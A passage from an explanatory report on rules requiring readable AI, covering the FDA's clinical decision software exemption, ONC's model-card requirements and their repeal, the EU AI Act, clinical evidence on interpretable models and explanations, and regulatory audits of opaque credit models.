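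Under the fourth criterion, a developer whose product meets the other three can avoid review by letting clinicians check the basis for its recommendations, or keep that basis hidden and accept regulation as a device. The legibility tax therefore can't be much larger than the cost of review. Suppose review would cost a developer $700,000, including sales lost during the wait. If a readable version would predict less well and reduce sales by $200,000, the developer would build it. If it would reduce sales by $2 million, the developer would keep the opaque model and pay for review. A ban on opaque models would force the developer to bear the $2 million loss.

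The exemption covers only software for professionals. Software that advises patients or their caregivers is a device however clearly it explains itself.

### What a clinician must be able to review

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling describe the intended users and patients and the inputs. It should also explain in plain language how the developer built and tested the algorithm, including the general approach, the data and the results of validation studies. For each patient, the software should show relevant information, such as whether any data are missing or unexpected. Developers can use a different approach if it still lets the clinician review the basis for the software's recommendations.

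Two of the FDA's examples show how much depends on disclosure. In both, a tool uses the patient's diagnosis and demographics to search a database of clinical studies and produces a ranked list of treatments. Neither tool supports an urgent decision.

| | Cancer drugs | Depression treatments |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs identified | Yes | Yes |
| Full reports of the studies | Identified, with a short summary of each study's strength | Not available |
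| Studies that best match this patient | Identified | Not identified |
| Warnings from the product labelling | Provided | Not provided |
| Is it a device? | No | Yes |

The two tools could use the same ranking method. The depression tool's developer could probably qualify for the exemption by adding the missing information, without changing any recommendations.

The FDA describes an opaque model that uses a patient's medical record and latest mammography report to suggest follow-up options. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The FDA would treat the software as a device because the developer doesn't adequately disclose the inputs or give enough detail about the training and validation data for clinicians to judge whether the results apply to their own patients, and because clinicians can't see which variables most influenced the recommendation.

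Those reasons do not include that the model learned from data or is too complicated to read. The FDA lists "AI/ML techniques" among the approaches a developer might summarise, alongside expert panels and statistical modelling, and applies its recommendations to software of any complexity. A developer could therefore argue that an opaque model qualifies if a post-hoc method, such as one based on Shapley values, identifies the key variables for each patient.

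The FDA doesn't say how accurate such an explanation must be. It suggests some developers may need usability testing, which could show whether clinicians understand an explanation but not whether it matches the model. The CFPB's circulars left a similar gap for lenders. The gap could matter more in medicine, because a clinician who trusts a wrong explanation may be more willing to follow a wrong recommendation.

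The fourth criterion also concerns what the developer intends the software to do, so a developer that provides good documentation doesn't lose the exemption just because busy doctors never open it. In its 2026 guidance, the FDA tried to make such documentation easier to use by recommending that developers put the most useful information first and avoid overloading the reader.

### Time-critical decisions and automation bias

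The FDA first issued final guidance on the four criteria in 2022 and revised it on 6 January 2026. FDA commissioner Marty Makary said the change would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, found it unusual that the FDA made such substantial changes without seeking public comment.

Covington, a law firm that advises medical companies, compared the two versions and concluded that the new one isn't a fundamental deregulatory shift. The main differences are:

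| Subject | 2022 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Software that gives only one recommendation | Outside the exemption, because the FDA expected a list of options | Still outside it, but the FDA won't enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| Urgent decisions | Software failed the third criterion | Software fails the fourth criterion |
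| Information for clinicians | Detailed recommendations | Mostly the same recommendations, with more emphasis on usability |

The FDA's 2022 position on single recommendations was awkward for readable software, because a tool applying a guideline with only one suitable drug would apparently have had to list unsuitable ones too. Its new position helps, but it is a promise not to enforce the rules, and a later FDA could withdraw that promise. Covington also points out that the FDA hasn't defined "clinically appropriate".

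The FDA moved urgent decisions from the third criterion to the fourth, which answered critics who said the Act didn't mention time pressure. It now reasons that a clinician making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. On 29 January it reissued the guidance to delete a reference to time-critical decisions that didn't match the new reasoning.

The FDA's argument rests partly on automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. A doctor might follow bad advice, or miss a problem because no alert appeared. The FDA believes this tendency gets stronger under time pressure, and treats the following tools differently as a result:

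| FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules | FDA will regulate as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's future risk of a cardiovascular event from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts the risk of such an event in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends a care pathway for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Uses near real-time measurements to predict death during the operation or hospital stay, so that staff can step up care at once |

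A software alert for sepsis or stroke is a device for the same reason, even if its model is easy to read. In another FDA example, software applies a scoring algorithm to a radiologist's report on a suspected stroke patient to decide whether the doctor should start a particular drug. The software is a device even if the doctor could check the score by hand in a minute, because the decision is urgent and the software gives a specific instruction.

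A reasonable objection is that the FDA treats a five-line score and a neural network alike, even though a readable model's main advantage in an emergency is that a doctor can check it quickly. The best argument for the FDA's position is that people under pressure may not check even a short score, so being able to check it offers little protection. Clinical studies of how clinicians use readable scores and explanations could show which side is right.

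The exemption therefore gives developers no reason to build readable models for urgent decisions. They face review either way, so they might as well choose whichever model performs best in testing. Covington adds that the FDA still hasn't said when a decision counts as time-critical, so a developer with a borderline product might build a readable version and then find that it needs review anyway.

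### Why image software can't use the exemption

Software that analyses medical images fails the first criterion, so it still counts as a device even if it meets the other three. The Act itself sets this limit. According to the FDA, the agency had regulated such products as devices for many years, and the Act left that unchanged.

The FDA interprets the limit broadly. Measuring a nodule, sharpening a scan and marking an abnormal area all count as analysis. An ordinary photograph counts as a medical image if software analyses it for a medical purpose. The limit also excludes repeated measurements, such as a heart trace or readings from a continuous glucose monitor, but not a single blood glucose result.

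The limit depends on the type of data, not on how readable the program is. Suppose a program measures a nodule in an image and recommends a follow-up scan if the nodule is wider than 8 millimetres. Anyone could understand that rule, but the program is a device because it takes the measurement from an image. A program that applied the same rule to a width a radiologist had measured and written in a report could qualify for the exemption.

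### What developers built

By early 2025 the FDA's public list included more than 1,000 authorised AI-enabled devices, roughly three-quarters of them in radiology. Opaque models are therefore well established in radiology, where making a model readable does not exempt it from device regulation.

That doesn't show that the law made developers prefer opaque models, because neural networks have such a large advantage on images that developers would probably have used them in radiology under almost any rule that allowed them. Measuring the exemption's effect would require comparing tools that use ordinary medical records for decisions that aren't urgent, since their developers have a real choice between opaque and interpretable models.

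That comparison is very hard to make because developers can decide for themselves that their software meets the four criteria, and they don't have to tell the FDA. The agency's list therefore leaves out the products that would show whether the exemption works, including any whose developers simplified their models to qualify.

The FDA's examples suggest how a developer could change a product to qualify without making the model more readable. The product could take the radiologist's report as input instead of the scan, predict risk over a year instead of a day, or offer a ranked list instead of one instruction.

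These changes can make a product less useful. A written report leaves out details that a neural network might find in the scan, and a one-year risk estimate is of little use to a hospital that needs to know which patients will deteriorate tonight. Comparing models on the same inputs would not reveal these losses, just as it would not reveal what is lost when lenders avoid data they would rather not disclose.

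The FDA's position on AI that produces text is less clear. Covington notes that the agency hasn't said how a chatbot for clinicians could meet the criteria, although it now accepts some software that drafts a summary and a diagnostic recommendation from a radiologist's findings, as long as a clinician reviews and finalises the result. The guidance mentions AI techniques once but gives no example of how to explain one, so Covington slightly overstates the gap in describing it as silent on AI.

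The fourth criterion would probably be difficult for a language model to meet. The model might give a doctor a recommendation and a list of published studies, all of which the doctor could read. But the recommendation might not be based on those studies, so the doctor could be reviewing evidence for the advice rather than the software's basis for it. The FDA hasn't said whether that would be enough.

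### HTI-1 and source attributes

A second federal rule asked developers to describe their predictive tools, whether or not the FDA regulated them. It came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products, according to the National Law Review. A major reason is that providers need certified software to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their pay.

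In 2012, before the current wave of AI, ONC began requiring certified decision support to display the source of its recommendations, such as a bibliographic citation (ONC, 2025). A citation works well for a reminder based on a published guideline, but it is much less useful for a model trained on a million patient records, because there may be no publication to cite.

ONC therefore wrote new requirements for predictive tools in a rule called HTI-1. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes the rule's definition of these tools, which covers technology that learns relationships from training data and produces a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. That includes a simple logistic regression as well as a neural network. Developers didn't have to offer predictive tools, but those that did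 had to give users information, called source attributes, to help them judge whether a tool was fair, valid, effective and safe.

From January 2025 there were 31 source attributes for predictive tools, according to Nonalgorithmic's blog post on medical AI, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). They included who built and funded the tool, whom it was meant for, its training data, known risks and performance, and how the developer would maintain it. People often called the resulting document a model card. Developers also had to manage the risks of their predictive tools and, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), publish information about how they did so.

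A model card describes a model without explaining how it works. It might show that a readmission model was trained on 200,000 patients in three cities and has an AUC of 0.78, but not why a particular patient's score is high. Developers could write a card for any kind of model, so HTI-1 added paperwork but didn't reduce accuracy. For the same reason, it gave them no incentive to build readable models.

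### HTI-5 and the end of the requirement

On 29 December 2025, ONC proposed removing the model card requirements in a rule called HTI-5. The law firm Reed Smith reported that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The proposal would also have removed 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria.

ONC received more than 6,400 comments on the proposal, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. The American Hospital Association, whose members buy this software, asked ONC to leave the decision-support requirements unchanged. Developers, who bore the cost of the documentation, had told ONC that most clinical users didn't engage with it.

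ONC released the final rule on 26 October 2026. It cuts 14 criteria instead of the planned 34, but still ends the model card requirements on 28 December 2026. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) notes that ONC is removing source attributes for evidence-based tools as well as predictive ones. Certified software will therefore no longer have to support even the older, citation-style information about a guideline reminder.

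Nonalgorithmic reports three reasons for ONC's decision. Clinicians rarely opened the model cards while treating patients, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and for a federal rule against discrimination in health care. The US health department expects HTI-5 to save about $1.55 billion, but that figure includes its other changes, so it doesn't measure the cost of the cards.

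The first reason is weaker than it looks, because counting how often clinicians opened the cards would miss other readers. Some commenters argued that the main readers were the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software. A nurse responding to an alert has no time to read about training data, but the committee that bought the tool might have read about it closely. However, a committee can also ask the vendor for the same information before signing a contract. Large hospitals probably have the bargaining power to get it, though small ones may not.

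The FDA exemption still gives developers a reason to write much of this documentation. The FDA's recommendations for the fourth criterion cover intended users and patients, training data and validation results, all of which are also on ONC's list. A developer that drops this information could lose the exemption and need FDA review. This incentive may be weak in practice, because nobody checks the documentation of exempt software before hospitals start using it.

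ONC's third reason, that safety is the FDA's responsibility, has a similar weakness. Nonalgorithmic points out that many decision-support tools in health records fall outside FDA review. For those tools, the rule against discrimination will be the main federal protection, and it isn't designed to catch a model that is equally inaccurate for everyone.

The same post describes a different kind of check, which compares an AI's answers with clinicians' decisions. In a Medicare pilot called WISeR, private companies use AI to help decide whether Medicare will pay for a treatment before the patient gets it. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. Clinicians therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests the AI hadn't approved. A model card written before the pilot couldn't have included that figure, and finding it would have required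 the same comparison even if the model were readable.

Hospitals could keep similar records of how often staff overrule a tool. The National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* reports that ONC kept its feedback requirements for evidence-based tools. ONC has no matching requirement for predictive tools. Clinicians' feedback would probably be more valuable for those tools, because nobody can look up the guideline behind a score.

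ONC is expected to propose its next rule, HTI-6, possibly before the end of 2026, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026), but it isn't clear whether the rule will contain new transparency requirements. Developers can also keep their cards voluntarily. If most do, hospitals were probably demanding the information anyway. Cards disappearing from products within a year or two would suggest that the rule was the main reason they existed.

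### Medical devices under the EU's AI Act

The European Union has no equivalent of the Cures Act exemption. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally falls into class IIa or higher, so an independent body has to assess it before sale. Letting a doctor check the software's reasoning doesn't remove that requirement.

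The AI Act adds transparency and oversight duties for high-risk AI. AI is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent assessment. The same duties apply to credit scoring, and a developer can again try to meet them with an explanation tool.

The FDA uses the risk of automation bias, or over-reliance on software, to decide which software it should review. The AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of that risk, in both urgent and routine decisions. A German hospital using a stroke alert will therefore need trained staff who know they might trust it too much, in addition to the assessment of the software before sale.

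The duties for AI in medical devices will begin in August 2028, eight months after those for credit scoring, because the amending law set a later date for AI in regulated products. The Act's right to an explanation of individual decisions covers listed high-risk uses, including credit scoring and emergency patient triage, but not medical devices in general. So a patient who wants to know why a diagnostic device missed a tumour will usually have to rely on other laws.

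## What do readability and explanations cost and gain in the clinic?

On ordinary patient records, readable models usually predict about as well as opaque ones, and reading them has exposed mistakes that could have killed patients. A points table can't be used on a raw medical scan, so developers of imaging software add explanations to opaque models instead. In experiments, these explanations have rarely helped clinicians notice when the software was wrong.

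### The pneumonia models

In the mid-1990s, a large research project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression on one dataset and a lead of about 0.02 on another. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the researchers still chose logistic regression for real patients.

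They changed course because of a third, less accurate method, which produced if-then rules that anyone could read. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

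Suppose, using invented figures, that 5% of asthmatic pneumonia patients die after intensive care and 20% would die if sent home, while 11% of all pneumonia patients die. A model trained on hospital records would predict a 5% risk of death for the next asthmatic patient. The hospital would consider her low-risk and send her home, where her risk is 20%. Credit data can mislead in the same way. In the scorecard manual's example, 60 hand-picked borrowers made serious delinquency look safe.

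The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They could have deleted the asthma input or retrained without asthmatic patients, but they couldn't tell what else the networks had got wrong. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received aggressive treatment and so looked safer than they were. The logistic regression had made the same mistake about asthma, but the researchers could correct it by changing one weight.

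The project therefore gave up 2 AUC points on one dataset and 9 on the other, although no law required a readable model. In return, doctors could check the model before anyone relied on it.

Caruana and colleagues returned to the second dataset two decades later with a GA2M, the additive model with grids for pairs of characteristics that also suits credit scoring. They trained it on 9,847 patients and tested it on another 4,352. They also used the method to predict which of about 100,000 patients would return to hospital within 30 days of leaving.

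| Model | Readable? | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model without grids | Yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA2M | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

On the pneumonia data, the GA2M beat both opaque models. It was also as accurate as the best neural networks from the 1990s, according to the AAAS conference abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. On the readmission data, it tied with the boosted trees, while logistic regression was 3 points behind. The legibility tax was about zero in both cases, but the researchers would have measured a substantial one if logistic regression had been their only legible model. They didn't use the other pneumonia dataset, where the neural networks had led by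 9 points.

The GA2M learned that asthma lowers risk, as every earlier model had. An expert could delete the asthma curve or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk. Other curves suggested that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain were protective, probably for the same reason. The 1990s project had missed both. The heart rate curve showed that the data contained no readings between 40 and 120, because hospital staff had recorded normal rates as zero.

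These repairs could lower the model's AUC, because the test patients with asthma had also gone to intensive care, and a model that rates them as high-risk will rank them wrongly against their recorded outcomes. A hospital that chose its model by test accuracy alone might pick the dangerous, unrepaired version.

The readmission model has 4,456 curves and grids, and Caruana and colleagues illustrated it by showing the six largest contributions for each of three patients. They estimate that fewer than 100 terms usually matter for any one patient, so a doctor could check a single prediction. But finding a mistake like the asthma one depends on somebody looking at the right curve. An error about a rare condition could go unnoticed in the 3,000th term and might be fatal for the few patients with that condition.

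### The gap across clinical prediction

Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues looked for the same gap across medicine in *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (2019). They collected 71 studies from 2016 and 2017 that tested logistic regression against methods such as random forests and neural networks, and extracted 282 comparisons. The median study had 1,250 patients.

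They then sorted the comparisons by how fair they were. In the 145 where both models used the same inputs, prepared in the same way, and were properly tested, the average difference was zero. In the other 137, machine learning was ahead by enough to raise an AUC of 0.80 to about 0.85.

The most common fault was a flawed test. For example, a researcher might try 50 settings for a neural network and report the score of the one that did best on the test patients. That score is partly luck, which gives the neural network an unfair advantage over a logistic regression with nothing to tune.

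The average difference of zero in the fair comparisons has a margin of error such that, if logistic regression scores 0.80, machine learning could average anywhere from about 0.77 to 0.83. The datasets may also be too small to show a gap that appears with hundreds of thousands of patients, as the readmission data suggest for plain logistic regression. On the other hand, only seven of the 71 studies checked whether any input had a curved effect in their logistic models, so most tested a fairly crude readable model.

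Newer reviews of single conditions have mixed results. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* (2025) covers models that predict which stroke patients will do badly even if surgeons reopen the blocked artery. Regression models averaged 0.83 and machine-learning models 0.81, but the machine-learning results ranged from 0.65 to 0.98. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of risk prediction models for anastomotic leak* (2026), on a complication of stomach-cancer surgery, reports 0.846 for machine learning and 0.775 for regression. That difference would be a large legibility tax, but it is based on two machine-learning studies and four regression studies and could be due to chance.

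Many hospitals couldn't measure such a gap on their own patients. *Predictors of Six-Month Functional Outcome After Chronic Subdural Hematoma Surgery* (2026) compares models on 78 people who had surgery for bleeding around the brain. Logistic regression scored 0.881 and XGBoost 0.885, but the researchers calculated that they could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.031 or more. They still recommended the logistic score for routine use because it was simpler and nothing showed that it was worse.

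Tabular foundation models, the strongest opaque models on credit data, have a less clear lead in medicine. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (2026) compares TabPFN, one of these models, with 12 older methods on 12 clinical tasks with between 788 and 139,528 patients. The older methods as a group matched TabPFN, but some of them are also opaque, so the result doesn't isolate how much predictive performance is lost by using a readable model.

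*Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (Ebrahim, 2026) examines calibration, meaning whether about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk go on to have the event. Calibration often matters more in medicine than ranking patients by risk, because doctors treat patients above a certain risk. Ebrahim simulated patients with known true risks and compared three foundation models with a form of logistic regression designed for rare events. In almost all of the 48 planned scenarios, two of the three were about as close to the true risks as the logistic model. The third, TabICLv2, was worse with 3,000 patients and rare events.

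The foundation models performed clearly better only where 200 patients had produced about six events. In a second set of 1,000 randomly drawn designs, they performed clearly better in 25% to 38%, mostly those with small samples and many inputs. A hospital with data on few patients may therefore lose more performance by insisting on a readable model than a hospital with data on thousands. The same pattern appeared with lenders holding 750 loans.

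### Why bedside scores spread without a mandate

Doctors used points tables long before the 2016 exemption for software that clinicians can check. In 1953 the anaesthetist Virginia Apgar published a score for newborn babies that gives 0, 1 or 2 for each of five signs, such as heart rate and breathing. A later score, CHA₂DS₂-VASc, estimates the risk of stroke in people with an irregular heartbeat called atrial fibrillation. A 78-year-old man with high blood pressure and diabetes gets 2 points for his age and 1 for each condition, for a total of 4.

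Doctors adopted these scores without any law requiring it, largely because a doctor can work one out in seconds from facts she already has, with no computer. A medical society can also print the whole model in a guideline, as European cardiologists did with CHA₂DS₂-VASc in 2010. Researchers at other hospitals can then test the score on their own patients without the developer's permission. Doctors can also change a score without retraining it, as the European guideline writers did in 2024 when they dropped the point for being female.

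Simplifying a model for clinical use reduces its accuracy somewhat. When Caruana and colleagues replaced the smooth curves in their pneumonia GA2M with age bands and other ranges that doctors had drawn up, its AUC fell by about 0.01. A bedside score loses more accuracy because it rounds the points and uses only a few inputs. Being easy to calculate by hand made up for this loss, but that matters less as hospitals move to electronic records and software can do the arithmetic.

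### Images

A readable model needs inputs that mean something by themselves, such as age. The brightness of one pixel in a chest X-ray doesn't mean anything by itself, and the same pixel shows a different part of the body if the patient stands an inch to the left. No points table or additive model comes close to a neural network at reading raw scans.

The readable pneumonia models relied on a person to record X-ray findings such as a collapsed lung. Some developers now have a neural network estimate features that a doctor would recognise instead, and a simpler model makes the prediction from them. A doctor can read the simpler model, but the network is still opaque.

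A rule requiring a fully readable model would therefore exclude nearly all useful imaging software. In practice, the choice is between using an opaque model alone and pairing it with an explanation, usually a saliency map, a heat map marking the parts of the image that most influenced the output.

### Do explanations help clinicians?

An explanation could help a clinician by persuading her to accept good advice she would otherwise have ignored, or by showing her that the advice is bad. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, JAMA, December 2023) tested both in a randomised experiment.

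The researchers recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read nine descriptions of patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. Two cases came without AI, to establish a baseline. Six came with an AI model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from one that the researchers had made systematically biased. They randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

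At baseline, clinicians were right in 73.0% of their assessments. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points.

| | Predictions alone | Predictions with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations added 1.5 points when the advice was good. When the advice was biased, they recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost, which was small enough to be due to chance. Clinicians were still much worse off than if they had seen no AI.

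A rough calculation from these figures suggests that, without explanations, the software would help on average only if fewer than about one in five predictions were as bad as the biased model's. With explanations, the limit would be about one in three, if their small benefits are real. How often the model is wrong matters far more than whether it explains its predictions. Clinicians may behave differently with a patient in front of them than when reading written cases.

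Jabbour concluded that researchers need to develop better explanation tools, according to Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Experiments that use only correct advice can't show whether a new tool helps clinicians recognize wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, for example, reports a benefit from explanations, but all the advice in the experiment was correct.

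*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies, 23 of them from 2025, in which clinicians judged or used explanations of imaging software. Clinicians generally liked the explanations, and trust rose in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly. Only six studies directly tested whether explanations protected clinicians from bad advice, and two of those found that they did.

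The better studies of saliency maps are mostly discouraging. In one, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's answer and 88.5% with the answer and a saliency map, so the map added only 0.8 percentage points. When the map prompted a surgeon to change a decision, the change was wrong 31% of the time. In another study, 28 clinicians assessing breast cancer became less accurate as the software gave them more detailed explanations. In a third, emergency physicians received an AI's reading of chest X-rays with heat maps during real shifts and didn't change their diagnoses, though that may be due as much to the AI's advice as to the maps.

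A larger experiment, covering 2,760 decisions by 92 radiologists, also found that heat maps didn't reduce reliance on incorrect suggestions. The reviewers left it out of their main analysis because its researchers had drawn the explanations by hand.

Explanations that make clinicians compare alternatives have done better. In one study, 16 clinicians saw similar past cases instead of a heat map, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In another, ten clinicians saw the evidence for and against a diagnosis, which improved both their accuracy and their judgement of when to trust the software. A third study, with only six clinicians, found that comparisons with typical examples raised their confidence in both right and wrong predictions. Ud Din and colleagues rated most of the 51 studies as having a high risk of bias, chiefly because so few clinicians took part, and none measured whether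 patients did better.

### Is it better to validate a model than to explain it?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* that explanations can't justify relying on a model for an individual patient. A heat map might highlight the lower left lung without showing whether the model responded to fluid, a shadow or a quirk of the scanner. The doctor assumes it responded to what she would have looked for herself, so the map can reassure her even when the model is wrong. Ghassemi and colleagues would rather hospitals relied on thorough testing, including on patients from other places, and they see explanations mainly as a tool for developers and auditors.

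London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, defends opaque models by comparing them with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and nobody fully understands why lithium steadies mood. Medical theories that seemed to explain a treatment have often turned out false. London argues that a doctor should ask whether a trial or careful test has shown that a drug or model works for her purpose.

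The pneumonia case is the hardest for this position. The neural networks would have passed an ordinary test on held-back patients, because those patients had received the same treatment as the ones in the training data. Only a test in which the model decided who stayed in hospital could have exposed the error, and asthmatic patients might have died in it. The rule about asthma exposed the danger before any such trial. Caruana (2017) draws the stronger conclusion that a human expert must be able to understand and edit a model before doctors use it.

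A defender of validation could fairly reply that the fault lay in using the wrong test. London's standard is that a model should work for its intended purpose, and predicting deaths under existing care isn't the same as deciding who needs that care. But somebody has to suspect a problem before designing a test for it, and reading the model is an easy way to find possible problems. A developer could also look for the asthma effect in a neural network by switching that input on and off. This works well for 46 inputs, though it could easily miss the effects of combinations of inputs.

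The comparison with drugs has another weakness, because a model's accuracy can depend on where a hospital uses it. Ebrahim tested his models on real data about sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The outcome they had to predict occurred in 4.9% of one population and 19% of another. Both the readable and the opaque models badly misjudged the overall risk in the new population. Adjusting them with data from 500 local patients removed most of the error. Even with a readable formula, a hospital would have needed a local test to find this problem.

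Others hold that patients are owed reasons even when the software is accurate. *Artificial Intelligence and Patient-Centered Decision-Making* (Bjerring and Busch, 2021) argues that a doctor who doesn't know why a system recommends a treatment can't properly help a patient weigh it against her values. Suppose software recommends surgery over radiotherapy because more patients survive five years, but the patient cares most about avoiding incontinence. She needs to know which outcome the software was optimizing and how patients like her fared under each option. A saliency map or a list of Shapley values contains neither, but good documentation and test results could supply both, even for an opaque model.

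Patients, like refused borrowers, need to know which facts about them the software used so that they can correct mistakes, such as a record of a stroke they never had. The clinic can show them those facts even if it cannot read the model.

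## What do the two cases suggest for rules requiring human-readable AI?

A rule requiring readable AI could last if it applied to every competitor and burdened each of them only slightly. A rule requiring only an explanation would probably change what developers write about their systems more than the systems themselves. Both lessons should be applied with care to large language models, because no points table can replace a language model, and people would instead read text that the model writes.

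### Simple models or audits?

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, treat the choice mathematically. A lender builds a model to predict default, and a regulator oversees it. The lender wants only accurate predictions. The regulator also wants something else, such as similar approval rates across ethnic groups, or caution about loans that would go bad in a recession. The regulator can't understand a model with hundreds of inputs, but it can understand a linear formula with a few. It has two options:

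1. Require a simple model. The lender may use only a linear formula with a few inputs. The regulator can read all of it, so it can dictate every weight.
2. Audit an opaque model. The lender may use any model. The regulator sees only the linear formula that best summarises the model's predictions using a few inputs, and it sets the weights that this summary must have.

Under an audit, the lender adjusts its model until the summary has the required weights, and otherwise keeps the predictions it prefers. Blattner and colleagues prove that the regulator does better with the audit exactly when:

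smallest average of (L − R − summary)² < smallest average of (R − simple model)²

The audit is better when a short formula can describe the difference between the lender's and the regulator's preferred predictions more closely, averaged over all applicants, than it can describe the regulator's ideal model.

Suppose a regulator can read only one fact about each applicant. Applicants fall into four equal groups, depending on whether they have paid late and whether they have a home-equity line, which is credit secured on a house. The table gives invented default risks for two disputes.

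| | Dispute 1: lender | Dispute 1: regulator | Dispute 2: lender | Dispute 2: regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never late, no home-equity line | 5% | 5% | 8% | 5% |
| Never late, home-equity line | 3% | 7% | 2% | 5% |
| Late, no home-equity line | 15% | 15% | 12% | 15% |
| Late, home-equity line | 13% | 17% | 18% | 15% |

In the first dispute, the lender treats a home-equity line as a good sign, while the regulator treats it as a bad one because it is considering a recession. If the regulator audits the predictions for people with a line, it finds an average predicted risk of 8% and requires 12%. The lender then adds four percentage points to each of those predictions, and its predictions match the regulator's for every applicant. A simple model using only late payments would predict either 6% or 16%, and would be off by one percentage point for every applicant.

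In the second dispute, the audit detects no error. The lender's average prediction is 5% for people who have never paid late and 15% for those who have, as the regulator wants, and the averages also match for home-equity lines. Yet the lender's prediction is off by three percentage points for every applicant, while the simple model using late payments would be exactly right.

Blattner and colleagues tested the two options on the credit files of about 300,000 Americans who opened a credit card in 2012. The opaque model, built with XGBoost, used 518 inputs, while the simple model and the audit each used five. The lender approved anyone with at least an 85% predicted chance of repaying. In the table, a lower squared error means more accurate predictions.

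| | Majority approval rate minus minority rate (percentage points) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque model, no audit | 4.55 | 0.0934 |
| Lender's simple model | 1.79 | 0.1103 |
| Regulator's preferred simple model | 1.00 | 0.1142 |
| Opaque model, general audit | 0.87 | 0.1025 |
| Opaque model, targeted audit | 0.04 | 0.1031 |

The audited opaque models were more accurate than the simple ones and had smaller gaps in approval rates. The general audit used the five inputs that best predicted repayment, while the targeted audit used the five that best predicted whether someone belonged to a minority. The targeted audit almost closed the approval gap. In a second test, the regulator cared about losses in a recession. Audited opaque models again beat simple ones, but targeting the audit made little difference.

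The test probably overstates how much predictive performance is lost by requiring a readable model. Its simple model had only five inputs and no bands, unlike a real scorecard. A linear model with all 518 inputs had an AUC of 0.860, against 0.867 for XGBoost, so most of the simple model's shortfall came from leaving inputs out. Blattner and colleagues report similar results with 10 and 20 inputs, but they didn't test a banded scorecard or a GA2M.

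### What an audit needs

The proof assumes that the regulator understands the data as well as the lender does and knows what it would predict for each kind of applicant. Otherwise, it couldn't work out which weights to demand. The proof also assumes that the summary correctly describes the lender's real model. Lenders can't take this for granted, since some of the explanation tools in FinRegLab's study did no better than picking inputs at random.

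The regulator must also have the power to make the lender change its model. European supervisors come closest, because a bank needs their approval before it uses its own model to calculate capital. US law doesn't let the CFPB set a model's weights, and in July 2026 Regulation B stopped covering unintended differences between groups, which the test in the table checks for.

A targeted audit also requires the regulator to know what the disagreement is about. The researchers in the pneumonia project didn't know that their models treated asthma as protective until they read one set of rules. An audit of some other input would have missed the error. The proof leaves out this strong argument for readable models. The argument is stronger still for general-purpose AI, whose developers worry about kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has thought to test for.

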